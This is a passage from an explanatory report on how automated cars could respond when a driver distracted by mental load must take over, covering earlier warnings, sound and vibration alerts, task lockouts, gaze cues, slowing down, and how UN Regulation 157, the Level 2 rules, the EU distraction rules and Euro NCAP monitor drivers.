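Drivers generally brake and steer more gently when they have more time to take over, so an earlier request should help a driver under cognitive load. The car can only make an earlier request if it identifies the problem sooner. This is easy for a motorway exit on the map, but a wreck in the lane would have to be detected 100 metres further away to give the driver three more seconds at 120 km/h. Earlier requests would also interrupt drivers more often for problems the car might have resolved by itself.

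DeepTake suggests that the car could warn the driver before any takeover request. If the car predicts that the driver would need more time to take over than it could provide, it would warn them to pay less attention to the non-driving task. This makes sense for long-lasting load, but the study evaluated only the predictions, not the warnings.

#### Stronger requests

A car could add a sound or a vibrating seat to the takeover request. According to DeepTake, Zhang and colleagues' review of 129 studies linked requests that drivers could hear or feel to faster takeovers than purely visual requests. That is a good reason to use sound or vibration for all drivers, but it doesn't show that drivers under cognitive load need something extra.

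Meteier and colleagues built a system that adapts to the driver. Every second, it estimated the driver's mental workload and overall state from the previous 90 seconds of heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. It then chose whether to accompany the visual warning with sound, vibration or both. Thirty-five drivers tried it in a rural and an urban scenario while doing a task on a tablet. The publication describes the data but doesn't report whether adapting the warning improved takeovers.

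#### Locking the task

The car can switch off a film or game on its own screen when it asks the driver to take over. This has little downside, since the driver should be stopping anyway, and it removes the temptation to finish a sentence or a level. But the car can't lock a phone it isn't connected to, and switching off a screen doesn't stop the driver from thinking about what was on it.

Radlmayr's and Peng's experiments ended the task automatically for every driver, so they can't show how much the lockout helped. A lockout might matter most for spoken tasks, which most of Wandtner's drivers continued after the takeover request if they could. The car could pause a call made through its own speakers, but an experiment would have to test whether the sudden silence distracts the driver.

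#### Guiding the driver's eyes

This response best fits the clearest effect of a spoken n-back: drivers stop checking their mirrors. A light beside the door mirror could show that a motorcycle is approaching, or the car could ask for a mirror check shortly before a planned takeover. Meteier and colleagues' system also used dashboard lights, a vibrating seat and a mobile app to keep drivers informed while the car drove itself. Such cues should help more with lane changes than with braking, but that remains a prediction.

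Drivers who aren't under cognitive load could use the same cues, so the car would not need to measure load before giving them. But people may learn to ignore a light that comes on all day.

#### Slowing down

A lower speed gives the driver more time to cover the same distance. Drivers in Radlmayr and colleagues' study faced a wreck 233 metres ahead, which is seven seconds away at 120 km/h and 8.4 seconds away at 100 km/h. If the driver starts braking after three seconds, the lower speed reduces the deceleration needed to stop from 4.2 to 2.6 m/s². This benefit is larger than the harm from most of the measured effects of the n-back.

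The calculation leaves out the traffic behind the car. A car that drops to 100 km/h whenever its driver gets into a conversation would annoy other road users and might cause some of the conflicts it is meant to prevent. Slowing down makes more sense when the system already predicts that the driver will have to take over soon.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The main rules check whether a driver is present, responsive and looking at the road. None of these checks measures cognitive load.

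The most important rule so far for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) on automated lane keeping, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In its original form, it counts a driver as available if at least two signs have shown this within the past 30 seconds. The signs can include blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the controls. Someone doing a 2-back task blinks and moves like anyone else, so this check would still count them as available.

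The same regulation already requires a task lockout, meaning that the car must suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in displays when it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is longer than the time budgets in most n-back experiments, but a driver can still take over after two seconds and pull into an occupied lane.

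Regulation 157 first applied only up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. The UN's vehicle forum was due to consider amending the regulation in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, so some details may have changed.

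Level 2 systems fall under different rules. The UN rules on driver assistance state that these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver" (EUR-Lex), and they focus on the driver's hands and eyes. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings require the car to monitor where the driver is looking, by day and by night (Council of the EU). A driver doing a spoken 2-back would pass these checks because the task occupies neither the hands nor the eyes.

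UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum also adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore choose to include cognitive load in its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) shows that one provision refers to the driver's gaze being on the area relevant to driving, which is again a test of where the driver looks.

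Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, can reward driver monitoring but can't require it. Bakhchina and colleagues justify their spoken n-back partly by comparing it to the phone-use scenario in the programme's 2026 protocol. The comparison is loose if that scenario involves looking at a handset, as it did in the 2023 version. A camera can detect a driver glancing down at a phone, but a driver on a hands-free call may never look away from the road.
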